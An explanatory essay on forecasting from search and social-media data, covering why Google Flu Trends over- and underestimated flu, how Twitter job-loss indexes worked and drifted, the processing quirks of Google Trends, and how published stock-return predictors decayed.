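When a pandemic came in the spring of 2009, the Google Flu Trends estimates were far too low. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, found that their correlation with official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 between late March and early August. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the total rise above normal levels in each series during the wave, and found that the rise in Flu Trends was about 3 percent of the rise in the official figures. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3 percent of emergency department visits, while the peak Flu Trends estimate for New York State was 1.4 percent.

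Oddly, Olson's team also reports a high R² (squared correlation) of 0.91 for the national data in nearly the same months. The two studies probably differ because Cook's team left out two weeks of intense news coverage, when the two series may have jumped together. A correlation that depends so heavily on two weeks is a poor measure of whether a surveillance system works.

Cook and colleagues traced much of the failure to particular searches. Terms about the complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, had supplied 48 percent of the search volume in the original model, and terms about flu symptoms only 8 percent. During the pandemic, people searched for complications much less than expected from the official flu figures, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked those figures closely. The season may also have contributed, since people may describe the same illness differently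 in summer and the model had no summer data. The official figures may have changed too, because in the first weeks of the pandemic people went to the doctor with milder illness than usual.

Google launched a new model in September 2009, trained on the earlier data plus the first months of the pandemic. It had about 160 terms, only 11 of them shared with the original, and symptom searches now made up 69 percent of the search volume. Its correlation with the official figures for the spring wave was 0.945, but this was an in-sample result because the training data included that wave. In the autumn, the model followed the much larger second wave out of sample with a correlation of 0.985.

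### Two years of overestimates

After two fairly good years, the new model's estimates began to run too high. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, count overestimates in 100 of the 108 weeks starting August 21, 2011. In January 2012, Flu Trends estimated 2.86 percent when the official figure was 1.74 percent. That was about 65 percent too high, but the gap was only 1.1 points and hardly anyone remarked on it. The problem became public only the next winter. In the week of January 13, 2013, Flu Trends estimated 10.56 percent, while the CDC reported 4.52 percent.

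Correlation does not measure errors of level, so it did not reveal the overestimate in the 2012–13 season. Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.90 for that season, even though Flu Trends put its intensity at 2.7 times the official level. Over longer periods R² did fall, from 0.91 in the fitting period to 0.64 afterwards for the original model, and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the updated one.

Lazer's team compared Flu Trends with two alternatives. One was a baseline that used only official figures at least two weeks old and the usual level for the time of year. The other combined these with Flu Trends. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points of doctor visits, were:

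| Estimate | Before Google's 2013 update | 2013–14 season |
|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | 0.211 |
| Delayed official data and season | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| All of these combined | 0.232 | 0.085 |

In the first column, Flu Trends did worse than a baseline that anyone could compute without search data, so it was not useful by itself. But adding it to that baseline cut the error by a quarter, so the searches still contained information about flu that the old official figures lacked. The differences in this column are statistically significant. The second column covers only 30 weeks, so its differences are not significant, although the combined model's advantage was significant when the team tested it across regions.

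### Why the errors were correctable

Some unpredictable error is unavoidable in forecasting, but the errors of Flu Trends were predictable in two ways. They were autocorrelated, meaning that a week with a large overestimate usually followed another, and they were seasonal, meaning that their size and direction depended on the time of year.

Suppose that on average 90 percent of each week's error carries over to the next. Official figures arrive two weeks late, so 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) of the latest known error should remain today. If Flu Trends was 3 points too high two weeks ago, the best guess is that it is now about 2.4 points too high, and a forecaster can subtract that amount. Under this assumption, the correction lowers the typical error by about 40 percent, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what caused the error.

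Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013), in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the episode, give the figures for the worst weeks. The last column below applies the crudest possible correction, which is to subtract the whole error from two weeks earlier:

| Week starting | Official | Flu Trends | Error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | +1.83 | |
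| December 30 | 4.65 | 8.62 | +3.97 | |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | +5.78 | +3.95 |
| January 13 | 4.52 | 10.56 | +6.04 | +2.07 |
| January 20 | 4.22 | 9.41 | +5.19 | −0.59 |

The correction lags while the error is growing and catches up once it levels off. Simply repeating the official figure from two weeks earlier would have done better still, with misses of 1.74, 0.13 and 0.11 points, because flu was nearly flat after its peak. The combined model of Lazer and colleagues lets the data decide how much weight each piece of information deserves:

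y_t = a + b₁g_t + b₂y_{t−2} + b₃(g_{t−2} − y_{t−2}) + b₄(g_{t−3} − y_{t−3}) + s_t

Here y is the official figure, g is the Flu Trends estimate, the two terms in brackets are its latest known errors, and s_t is an adjustment for the week of the year. Google's engineers had all of these numbers. They used the official figures to build the model but not to correct its weekly estimates.

Google also left the model unchanged for a long time. In 2011, Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its models every year. But in 2013, Copeland and colleagues explained that they had evaluated the model after each season without refitting it, because the 2009 version had been performing well.

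### What caused the overestimates?

Overfitting to winter is a convincing explanation for the missed pandemic, which began in spring, but it is less obvious why overfitting would lead to two years of overestimates. The most direct evidence comes from Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*. They worked with Google's Flu Trends team and had the search data that outsiders lacked. They rebuilt the original method, refitted it before each flu season, and measured each search term's influence by removing it and seeing how the estimate changed.

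Their version badly overestimated flu for 21 weeks from December 2011. In those weeks the term "rsv" (respiratory syncytial virus, a different infection) made up an average of 24.5 percent of the signal. "Flu symptoms" made up 17.5 percent, and the other three leading terms were a cough medicine, pneumonia symptoms and upper respiratory infections. Because the method added all its terms together, a surge in any one of them directly raised the estimate.

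This is strong evidence about which searches inflated the rebuilt model's estimates, but it doesn't explain why people made more of them. The rebuilt model also wasn't the one Google was running. Its best season was 2012–13, when its average error was 9.5 percent and the live system had its worst season. The rebuilt model had been refitted on data through the previous season, so much of the live system's error may have come from an outdated equation. Google's own figures suggest that refitting would have helped less. Retraining the live model on data through 2012 would have lowered the estimate for the week of January 13 from 10.56 to 8.21 percent, still far above 4.52. The elastic net, which gives each search term its own weight and drops most of them, would have given 5.82, although the engineers tested it after they knew what had gone wrong.

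Winter search terms can be useful as long as flu arrives on schedule, because they indicate the time of year. In the most accurate search-only model that Lampos's team tested, a group of searches that included "nba injury report" supplied 62 percent of the signal around the 2012–13 peak.

Copeland and colleagues at Google proposed that heavy news coverage in 2012–13 had led worried but healthy people to search for flu. The system already removed sudden spikes, which typically last three to seven days, but it had no way to correct for interest that stayed high for a whole season. Their one direct observation of publicity affecting a search came from 2008, when the *New York Times* printed a term that the model used and traffic on that term rose immediately. For the 2012–13 season, they offered a chart of news volume against the size of the error, which can show that the two rose together but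 not that one caused the other.

Lazer and colleagues call this explanation tenuous. They note that the estimates were already proportionally far too high a year before the surge in coverage, and that the model had performed well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009. The argument from timing is strong, but the one from earlier scares is weaker than it looks because Google trained the 2009 model on data that included both, so its good fit in those periods was not an out-of-sample result. Media alarm could well have worsened the overestimates in the second winter without having started them.

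Lazer's team suspected changes to Google's search service. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could lead people with any winter illness to search more about flu. The timing fits the start of the overestimates in August 2011. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold also rose and fell with the errors. Still, this evidence is circumstantial. Nobody outside Google could compare users who saw the suggestions with users who did not. Google also kept the model's search terms secret, partly because publishing them would have attracted extra searches that distort the estimates.

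The explanations could all be true, and the evidence does not reliably show how much each contributed. Media alarm and new search suggestions would both alter the factor p_t(y | x), since the same amount of illness would produce more searches. A forecaster watching the weekly errors would have seen the same persistent overestimate in either case.

### Was it a mistake to give up?

Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015. Kandula and Shaman argue that the system's bad reputation is largely undeserved, because people judged it as a replacement for official surveillance when its designers had intended a supplement. Using official figures as first released, they trained a model to correct each Flu Trends estimate based on the previous three weeks of estimates and official figures. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44 percent when 2012–13 was excluded, and by 89 percent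 in 2012–13, from 5.753 to 0.617 (the abstract gives 80 percent).

A forecast from official data alone had a lower squared error that season (0.431) than the corrected estimates, so the correction prevented a very large error but did not make the search data helpful. In each of the other four seasons, the corrected estimates were better than the official data alone. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, also found that search data reduced out-of-sample error, by 16.0 to 52.7 percent, in a model that they refitted continually.

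Search data improve forecasts more when official figures arrive later. Lampos and colleagues found that, over 2009–2013, forecasts from week-old official figures alone were off by an average of 8.2 percent of the true value, and that adding the best search model reduced this to 5.7 percent. With figures two weeks old, the error fell from 14.3 to 7.3 percent. A country with slow or interrupted reporting would therefore have more to gain than the United States, if it had enough past data to train a model.

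Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that a rule using only the most recent week's flu rate forecast more accurately than Flu Trends. They credit the rule's simplicity, since it cannot overfit and adapts quickly. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that every complex model should be compared with a simple rule, but doubts that simplicity explains the result and suggests that adaptability matters more. Castle seems right, because a forecast that always gives the average of past winters is just as simple and would also have missed the pandemic.

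Much of the disagreement arises because people use "Google Flu Trends" to mean either the published equation or the general method of estimating flu from searches. The equation failed when it was left unchanged for years and never corrected with recent official figures. The method did much better when researchers kept refitting it and combined it with official data. Kandula and Shaman report that their search-based estimates had no large errors in the 2017–18 and 2018–19 seasons, although both had unusually large and long outbreaks.

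The essay *Bring back Google Flu Trends* argues that public health agencies should adopt such combined systems, and blames their absence partly on Google's refusal to share the data that would have let others repair the original. It also concedes that COVID-19 has made the task harder by changing what people search for. In the spring of 2020, searches for "flu" were unusually high even though flu activity was normal for the time of year. An equation left unchanged since 2019 would probably have produced another large overestimate, and a correction based on official figures could not have begun to reduce it until those figures arrived.

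## Why search and social media signals are unstable

Outsiders could see that Google Flu Trends was overestimating flu, but they could not tell why, because many things besides flu affect how often people search for it. Every social signal has this problem, because it depends on whether people mention an event and how they word it, and because the platform's owner can change both the service and the data it releases.

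The University of Michigan Social Media Job Loss Index, which Antenucci and colleagues built from tweets, starts from a simple idea: some people who lose their jobs say so on Twitter. In simplified form, the weekly rate of matching tweets is

x = (L × a × d × w + f) / N

Here L is the number of people who lose their jobs, a is the share of them who use Twitter, and d is the average number of tweets each of those users posts about it. The search phrases match a share w of these tweets, plus f tweets that have nothing to do with losing a job. N is the total number of tweets.

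Suppose L is 300,000, a is 0.2, d is 0.05, w is 0.3 and f is zero. The phrases then match 900 tweets. If users become a little more reserved and d falls to 0.04, the count drops to 720, as it would if 60,000 fewer people had lost their jobs. The forecaster wants to know L but observes only x, so they need separate checks to detect changes in the other quantities.

### Who uses the platform, and what they post about

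The make-up of a platform's users can change quickly. Lee and colleagues report that Twitter's user demographics, moderation and data policies all shifted after its change of ownership. An analyst can look for demographic shifts by estimating users' age, sex and location in each period and comparing the estimates with census figures. These estimates are rough. Antenucci's program identified the correct age bracket, out of six, for 47.3 percent of test users and the correct sex for 82.4 percent. Search data raises a similar concern about the search engine's market share. *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026), which describes a year-long archive of trending searches, notes that Google is less popular than Yandex in Russia and Naver in South Korea. It recommends accounting for market share and adding data from other sources where possible.

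What people post about depends on the news as well as on their own lives. Antenucci and colleagues checked whether tweets containing "unemployment" became more common in weeks when the government released its monthly employment report. The rate was 49.4 per million tweets in other weeks and 17.4 higher in report weeks, an increase of about a third. They subtracted this effect, then confirmed that the finished index no longer rose noticeably in those weeks. The same adjustment would work for any scheduled event, but not for one-off news. Lee's team suspects that widely reported layoffs at technology companies led more people to post about losing their jobs during the period they studied.

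People also don't post about everything that happens to them. Official unemployment claims peak around the turn of the year and in summer, when seasonal jobs end, but tweets about job loss do not. Antenucci and colleagues suggest that people don't bother to announce the end of a job they knew was temporary.

### Words that change meaning

"Pink slip" is an American expression for a dismissal notice, so it seemed a natural choice for the Michigan index. Its use jumped in December 2012. The researchers suspected that the cause was a UGG footwear marketing campaign, also called "Pink Slip", which had launched on November 19 with the football player Tom Brady.

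They could see that something was wrong with "pink slip" by comparing it with the other nine signals. Most of the ten rose and fell together, with correlations as high as 0.66, but the correlations between "pink slip" and the others were only −0.14 to 0.02. The index combined the ten signals using principal component analysis, which chooses weights that capture as much of their shared movement as possible. "Pink slip" therefore received a small negative weight, and the spike had little effect on the index.

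Reading the matched tweets also showed that the pattern "lost * work", where the star stands for any word, mostly caught people with computer trouble who had "lost all my work". The team dropped it, along with "let go" and "sacked", which appeared far too often to refer only to dismissals. An analyst should read the matched tweets in every period, because comparing phrases with each other reveals a problem only when one of them departs from the rest. If users gradually replace all the old expressions with new slang, the phrases decline together and still correlate well.

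### Suggestions, automated posts and chatbots

Platforms also influence the count directly, as Google may have done when it began suggesting related searches to people looking up symptoms. An outsider can look for such effects by comparing searches the platform suggests with similar ones it doesn't.

Automated and mass-produced posts increase f. In *Supplementary Information for Can Social Media Reliably Estimate Unemployment?*, Lee, Tonneau and colleagues describe removing near-duplicate tweets about holiday cash giveaways, which would have created false spikes in the unemployment signal. The commercial archive that Conrad and colleagues used had already removed spam by an unpublished method, so its customers could not know whether the filter had changed. A practical check is to count near-identical posts in each period and recalculate the signal without them.

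Chatbots could reduce the number of health searches. Springer, Strzelecki and colleagues (2025) note in *Setting trends with google* that AI-based search engines are starting to emerge. If a tenth of the people who would have searched Google for flu symptoms ask a chatbot instead, symptom searches fall by a tenth with no change in illness. Google Trends, the company's public tool for search data, reports each term as a share of all searches, so the effect there is harder to predict. A term's share would stay the same if every kind of search declined by a tenth, and would fall only if health questions moved to chatbots faster than other questions did. One way to test for this is to compare the ratio of searches to official cases from season to season, both for questions that a chatbot answers well and for searches where it is a poor substitute, such as finding the nearest open pharmacy.

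### How Google Trends produces its numbers

Researchers who collect tweets can count them, but Google Trends doesn't release search counts. It draws a sample of searches, calculates a term's share of them, replaces very low values with zero to protect privacy, and rescales the result so that the highest value in the requested period is 100. Each step can change the numbers even when search behaviour stays the same.

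Google Trends figures come from a sample of searches, which adds random noise. If the sample contains k searches for a term, the typical relative error is about 1/√k, or 1 percent for 10,000 searches and 20 percent for 25. Figures for rare terms and small regions are therefore much noisier. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) explains that Google stores each result for 24 hours and then draws a new sample, so the same request gives different numbers on different days. Springer and colleagues recommend averaging several downloads, but Djorno and colleagues object that this may be impractical for a forecaster who needs an estimate today. Google also keeps two separate samples, one for the last seven days and another that runs from 2004 to 72 hours before the request, so a model fitted on the historical sample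 may get its newest inputs from the other.

Rescaling can change old values. Suppose a term made up 2 of every 1,000 searches last week and 4 of every 1,000 at its peak. If the peak is set to 100, last week's value is 50. If a later outbreak raises the share to 8 of every 1,000, a new download gives the same week a value of 25. An analyst who fits a model to the new download is using information about a peak that had not yet happened that week.

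Long daily series require further rescaling because the analyst has to join several downloads. For example, *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) joined 250-day pieces into a series of 1,919 days, using 45-day overlaps to match the scales of neighbouring pieces. That takes about nine joins. If each join introduces an independent scaling error of 3 percent, the scales at the two ends of the series could typically differ by about 9 percent (3 × √9).

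Google also changes the system. Its charts carry notes about improvements to data collection from the start of 2016, 2017 and 2022, but Springer and colleagues found no clear documentation of what changed. Djorno's team cites a report that the 2022 change raised search volumes compared with earlier data. They also found that zeros in their dataset increased by 40 percent at the start of 2024. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros slightly more than doubled between downloads made in February and April of that year.

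Some sudden shifts don't match any announced change. Google Trends lets users request data for an exact search term or for a topic, which groups related searches in all languages. Springer and colleagues found that the topic "organ donation" dropped sharply at the end of 2016. The search term "organ donation" did not fall nearly as much, even though it supplied much of the topic's volume. They concluded that the topic data for that period may be unreliable.

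One good check is to compare a topic with its main search term. Analysts can also save every download with its date and request the same past period again at intervals. Past searches can't change, so any shift larger than sampling noise must come from Google's processing. Analysts could also follow a few dozen everyday terms unrelated to the outcome, since a simultaneous jump in most of them would suggest that the provider had changed its processing.

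These defects are large enough to affect forecasts. When Djorno's team added raw search data to a model of American flu hospitalisations, its forecasts became less accurate. They then grouped related terms so that fewer values fell to zero, smoothed the series using only past data, and removed long-term trends. With the cleaned data, forecasts were 58 percent more accurate than those without search data at the national level and 24 percent more accurate at the state level. This suggests that the raw data contain useful information obscured by the defects, but the test was retrospective. Hospitals have had to report these admissions only since February 2022, so there are few winters to compare, and each cleaning step adds choices that could happen to suit those winters.

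### Who can still get the data

Search and social media signals can become unavailable when a company changes or closes the service that supplies them. Twitter changed its public API, the interface through which programs request data, after June 2013. Antenucci's team could no longer collect large numbers of tweets from particular people, so their estimates of users' age and sex stop at that date. Apple bought Topsy, the archive that supplied Conrad's tweets, and the service no longer exists. In 2019, Google closed Correlate, a tool for finding search terms that move with a given series. Djorno's team had to supplement a list of flu terms that earlier researchers had found with Correlate in 2009 and 2010.

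Access to Twitter, now X, has become much more restricted since 2023, which Lee and colleagues say makes their method hard to repeat in real time. They hope that regulation such as the European Union's Digital Services Act may restore some access for researchers. By contrast, Google (2025) announced an early test version of an API for Trends in July 2025. For years before that, the website had been the main way to get the data.

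Losing part of the data is also a problem, and analysts can estimate its effect in advance by discarding some of the data they have. When Lee's team removed half of their users at random, the forecast error rose by 44.3 percent. Keeping the half most likely to post about unemployment limited the increase to 13.1 percent.

### Why did the Michigan index stop following claims?

Antenucci and colleagues took more care than most to avoid chance relationships. In preliminary work, they ranked phrases by how well they correlated with unemployment, and none of the top 100 was plausibly connected to it. They therefore chose phrases by hand, starting with ones such as "laid off" and adding likely misspellings. The final 27 phrases matched 2.4 million of the 19.3 billion tweets in their sample. An equation with a constant and the combined signal from these phrases explained 59 percent of the variation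 in weekly unemployment claims between July 2011 and November 2013.

The team also warned that rapid changes in how people use social media could make the relationship unstable. They hoped that refitting the equation every week would help, but it did not prevent the divergence of mid-2014. Conrad and colleagues don't trace the cause. Any of the changes described above could have contributed, and two features of the index made it vulnerable.

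One reason is that the close match between unemployment claims and tweets about job loss depended partly on a shared trend. Both declined over the 28 months. But the researchers' indexes of tweets about looking for work and tweets advertising jobs also declined, while the official rate of job openings rose from 2.4 percent in July 2011 to 2.8 percent in late 2013. The researchers suggest that their indexes measure something different from the official rate, and that employers and workers were finding each other more easily. A simpler possible explanation is that Twitter was changing and tweets about work of any kind were becoming a smaller share of the total. In that case, the match came partly from two unrelated declines and would have ended whenever either changed pace. An analyst could test this by counting everyday phrases about work, such as "my boss" or "late for work". If they declined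 at the same rate as "lost my job", the cause was probably the platform.

This can't be the whole explanation for the early success. The index rose with claims after Hurricane Sandy in late 2012 and predicted some of the errors in the professional consensus forecast. It probably contained real information about sudden job losses but measured their long-run level less reliably.

The other weakness was that the equation did not include recent claims. When the index drifted from the official figures, only the weekly refitting pulled it back, and refitting corrects a structural break slowly. Six months after a break in July 2014, only 26 of the 182 weeks in the training window would have come after it, so refitting the constant would have corrected about a seventh of the error. Google Flu Trends had much the same flaw. Antenucci's team had a better reason for leaving out recent data, because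 they wanted a measure of the labour market independent of the official one, and adding last week's claims would have made it less independent.

### A classifier instead of fixed phrases

Lee and colleagues tried to fix two of the weak points, the choice of words and the make-up of the users. They trained a language model, JoblessBERT, to recognise tweets by unemployed users instead of relying on fixed phrases. They paid people to label 4,506 tweets and trained the model on these. Over 13 rounds, they then used the model to pick another 4,332 tweets for labelling, looking for wordings it had not yet learned. The finished classifier recognises expressions such as "needa job" that a fixed list would probably miss.

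Recall is the share of relevant tweets that a method finds, and precision is the share of the tweets it selects that are relevant. A list of 75 fixed phrases had a recall of 29.3 percent and a precision of 93.1 percent. JoblessBERT, a classifier, had a recall of 76.5 percent at the same precision. Out of 1,000 relevant tweets, the phrase list would find 293, along with about 22 false matches, and JoblessBERT would find 765, along with about 57 false matches.

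JoblessBERT's recall was 2.6 times as high as the phrase list's on a test sample of 3,546 tweets, but in the full dataset it identified nearly 13 times as many unemployed users. The test sample may not closely resemble ordinary tweets. If so, the phrase list misses more in ordinary tweets than it did in the test, or JoblessBERT makes more false matches, or both.

To correct for the make-up of Twitter's users, the team divided them into 408 groups by age, sex and state. They calculated the share of active users in each group who posted about being unemployed, then weighted the groups by their size in the labour force:

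index = Σ (Lᵍ × Uᵍ / Nᵍ) / Σ Lᵍ

For group g, L is now the number of people in the labour force, U the number of Twitter users who say they are unemployed, and N the number of active users. Suppose 2 percent of younger users and 1 percent of older users say they are unemployed. If younger people make up 70 percent of users, the raw share is 1.7 percent. If they later make up only 50 percent, the raw share drops to 1.5 percent, even though nobody's job has changed. If younger people make up 30 percent of the labour force, the weighted index is 1.3 percent in both cases.

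This correction would not help if people within a group became more or less willing to post. It also relies on a program that guesses age, often incorrectly, from profile pictures and other account details. Even so, adding the classifier's weighted index to a model without tweets lowered the forecast error by 54.3 percent, compared with 38.6 percent for the unweighted index. Weighting made almost no difference to the phrase-based index.

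### How the forecasting test worked

According to the article, the tweets were collected between January 2020 and December 2022, but the forecasting equation is first trained on data from 2016 to 2019. The supplement says the tweets were posted between January 2009 and December 2022, so they do cover the training years. Together, these descriptions imply that the team gathered the older tweets retrospectively. If so, people who had deleted their accounts by 2020 would be missing from the earlier years.

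The supplement also shows that the equation did not stay fixed after 2019. Lee and colleagues re-estimated it every week on the most recent four years. The good results are therefore evidence for a method that an analyst keeps refitting, and they don't show that an equation frozen in 2019 would have lasted. In its final form before each official release, the equation was

y_t = c + θ₁u₁ + … + θ₇u₇ + γf_t + β₀y_{t−1} + … + β_p y_{t−1−p}

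where y is weekly claims, u₁ to u₇ are the last seven daily values of the Twitter index, and f is the professional consensus. Unlike the Michigan equation, it includes recent claims. The baseline was the same equation without the Twitter terms.

The team measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Averaged over the two weeks before each release, the phrase-based index lowered the baseline's RMSE by 28.5 percent and JoblessBERT by 54.3 percent.

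The most striking improvement came in the week ending March 21, 2020, when claims jumped to 2.90 million. The forecasts, in millions, were:

| Model | Friday, March 20 | Wednesday, March 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without tweets | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| With phrase list | 2.32 | 2.52 |
| With JoblessBERT | 2.66 | 2.80 |

Weeks like this dominate the overall result because RMSE squares the errors. The baseline missed by 2.57 million in that one March week, about 86 times as much as a miss of 30,000 in an ordinary week. After squaring, that week counts as much as roughly 7,300 such ordinary weeks, and the whole test has only 156 weeks. The 54.3 percent improvement therefore mostly reflects the spring of 2020.

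The evidence for calmer periods is less precise. Lee and colleagues report that JoblessBERT beat the consensus-based baseline in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they show the size of each year's gain only in a chart. Their figures for the pandemic and the period after it compare the two Twitter indexes. JoblessBERT's index had an RMSE about 35 percent lower than the phrase-based index from March to June 2020, and about 32 percent lower afterwards. The classifier therefore kept its advantage over fixed phrases in calmer times, but these figures don't measure how much it added to the professional forecast.

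The team also checked whether the model worked only when unemployment was in the news, using Google searches for "unemployment" to measure attention. The model's error was 15 percent higher in the 25 percent of weeks with the least attention than in the 25 percent with the most. This is fairly good evidence that the signal didn't come only from people reacting to headlines.

### Would it have worked after 2022?

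The March 2020 forecasts are reconstructions, since JoblessBERT did not exist at the time. The team trained it on tweets that were posted before December 2020 and that people labelled between January and July 2021, so it may have learned expressions that became common only during the pandemic. This is a milder problem than fitting the equation to the test data, because the labels recorded whether a tweet's author was unemployed, not how many people filed claims. But the finished system could not have run before about August 2021, so it could have made only about 17 months of the forecasts in real time.

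A separate team at the Federal Reserve reached similar conclusions in *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time* (Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues, 2023). The team trained its own neural network to find tweets about job loss. They found that the resulting measure tracked job losses well during the pandemic and added information that weekly claims did not contain. Lee's result is therefore less likely to depend on the details of one classifier. But both studies used Twitter and drew their strongest evidence from the pandemic recession.

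Neither study shows whether the method would work on X today. Lee's data end in December 2022, before the restrictions on access, and the platform has changed since then. Lee and coauthors call their study a proof of concept and expect that any such model will need continual adaptation.

In their results, a phrase list much like Antenucci's still lowered the forecast error by 28.5 percent in 2020–2022, more than five years after the Michigan index became inaccurate. People were evidently still announcing job losses in those words. This suggests that an important reason the Michigan index failed was that its equation left out recent claims, although a shock as large as the one in March 2020 would show up even in a poor signal. Lee's archive of tweets goes back to 2009, so the team could settle much of this by running both the phrase list and the classifier through 2014 and 2015, with and without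 recent claims in the equation.

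## Forecasts that change what they predict

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default will charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give this as an example of a performative forecast, one that influences the outcome it predicts. Such a forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. If the police send extra patrols to a street where a model predicts burglaries, the patrols may deter the burglars, and the forecast will look too high.

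A platform's users or software can change whether or not anyone forecasts from its data. But performative effects begin only when people act on the forecasts, so a test on past data cannot reveal them. For example, an analyst who simulates burglary forecasts for 2015 scores them against burglaries that happened when no one was using such forecasts.

Nowcasts are less able to change what they estimate, since an estimate of this week's flu cannot affect how many people have already fallen ill. News reports about a high estimate could still lead healthy people to search for flu, which would change the search data that some nowcasts use. The best evidence that forecasts change what they predict comes from the stock market, where people who believe a forecast can trade on it and move the price.

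### What happened to published stock predictors

Suppose researchers discover that shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts tend to earn high returns later. Traders who read the study buy those shares now, the price rises at once, and less of the return is left for later. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, looked for this effect in 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. The predictors compare stocks with each other and do not forecast the market as a whole. For most of them, the researchers formed a portfolio each month that bought the fifth of stocks with the best prospects and sold short the fifth with the worst. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and gains if the price falls.)

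They measured each portfolio's return in the original study's sample (323 months on average), between the end of that sample and publication (56 months), and after publication (156 months). The average monthly returns in the three periods were 0.582, 0.402 and 0.264 percent. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, the estimated decline was 26 percent between the end of the sample and publication, and 58 percent after publication.

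Researchers can separate the effects of luck and trading by looking at returns between the end of the original sample and publication. If a predictor looked good only because researchers had searched through many candidates, its return should vanish as soon as the original sample ends. If it reflects a pricing mistake that few traders know about, the return should last until publication and then shrink. If the return compensates investors for risk, it should persist after publication, because investors who know about a risk still want to be paid for bearing it. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 percentage points of the decline to statistical bias and at least 32 to traders who learned from the publications.

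This division assumes that traders don't know about a predictor before publication, but some do, because academics circulate drafts for years. Trading in the relevant stocks was already higher than usual before publication. Such early trading would make 26 percent too high an estimate of luck and 32 percent too low an estimate of the effect of trading, so McLean and Pontiff call them upper and lower bounds.

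The division also assumes that nothing else reduced returns at the same time. Trading became much cheaper over these decades, which would have helped traders remove pricing mistakes even if academics had published nothing. To check this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month. The decline after publication was still 53 percent.

Returns in the first 12 months after the sample ended were almost the same as before, though a decline caused by luck running out should begin immediately. Monthly returns then fell by more than 0.2 percentage points, stayed at about that level until two years after publication, and were about 0.4 points down in the third and fourth years. This looks more like traders gradually learning about the predictors than like luck running out, although McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for such short periods are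 noisy. Even the estimated 26 percent decline before publication has a standard error of about 13 points, so the true decline could be anything from roughly zero to a half. A May 2013 draft of the study, which covered 82 predictors, put the declines before and after publication at about 10 and 35 percent. Both estimates were higher in the final version, but the gap between them changed less, from 25 to 32 points.

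Data on trading support the idea that publication attracts traders. In the original samples, short sellers had borrowed slightly more of the stocks with the worst predicted returns than of those with the best, a gap of 0.143 percent of shares outstanding. After publication, the gap was 0.315 percentage points larger. The returns of portfolios based on a predictor also began to move with those of other published predictors and largely stopped moving with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same funds were trading on all the published predictors.

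### The reply from other countries

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, repeated the exercise with 241 predictors in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. Their American results were close to the earlier ones, with declines of 38 percent before publication and 62 percent after it. But none of the other 38 markets had a reliable decline after publication. The average monthly returns, in percent, were:

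| Study and market | Original sample | After sample, before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and Pontiff, United States | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Jacobs and Müller, United States | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Jacobs and Müller, other markets | 0.37–0.48 | 0.44–0.60 | 0.42–0.56 |

The ranges in the last row cover different groups of countries and ways of averaging them. Researchers had found most of these predictors in American data, and a pattern that was pure luck there would not be expected to appear in Germany or Canada. Yet the predictors earned about two thirds of their original American returns in the major foreign markets in periods after the original samples. Jacobs and Müller conclude that most of the predictors reflect real pricing mistakes, and that the American decline, including the part before publication, is mainly due to trading.

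Jacobs and Müller suggest that traders leave the same mistakes alone abroad because barriers to investing across borders keep the markets separate. When they looked only at large companies and at predictors that had been similarly profitable everywhere, they did find some declines abroad. In one version of this test, returns fell by 25 to 38 percent abroad and by 76 to 82 percent in the United States. These declines fit the explanation, but only three of the twelve foreign estimates of this kind were statistically reliable.

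Earlier periods also provide contrary evidence. Jacobs and Müller cite a study by Linnainmaa and Roberts, who tested 36 American predictors built from company accounts and found that returns, adjusted for market risk, were about 60 percent lower both before and after the original samples. Investors could not have traded on studies that did not yet exist, so trading cannot explain the lower earlier returns. Linnainmaa and Roberts blame data mining. By contrast, Chen and Zimmermann estimate that statistical bias accounts for only 12 percent of the original returns. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of predictors, since accounting ratios could be more prone to data mining than other predictors.

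For an investor deciding whether to use a published American predictor, the total decline of about 60 percent matters more than how much of it is due to trading and how much to luck. That split matters for what might happen next, because a real pricing mistake could return if traders lost interest in it, while there is no reason to expect a lucky result to recur.

### Trading on Google searches

In *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets* (2013), Preis, Moat and Stanley tested a trading rule on 98 search terms, using data from 2004 to 2011. If v_t is the search volume for a term this week and m_{t−1} is its average over the preceding weeks, the rule for next week is

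position = −sign(v_t − m_{t−1})

One trading strategy is to bet that the Dow Jones index will fall when people search for "debt" more than usual, and that it will rise otherwise. Warwick Business School's *Tobias Preis finds out if Google can predict the stock market* reports that such a strategy could have made a substantial profit.

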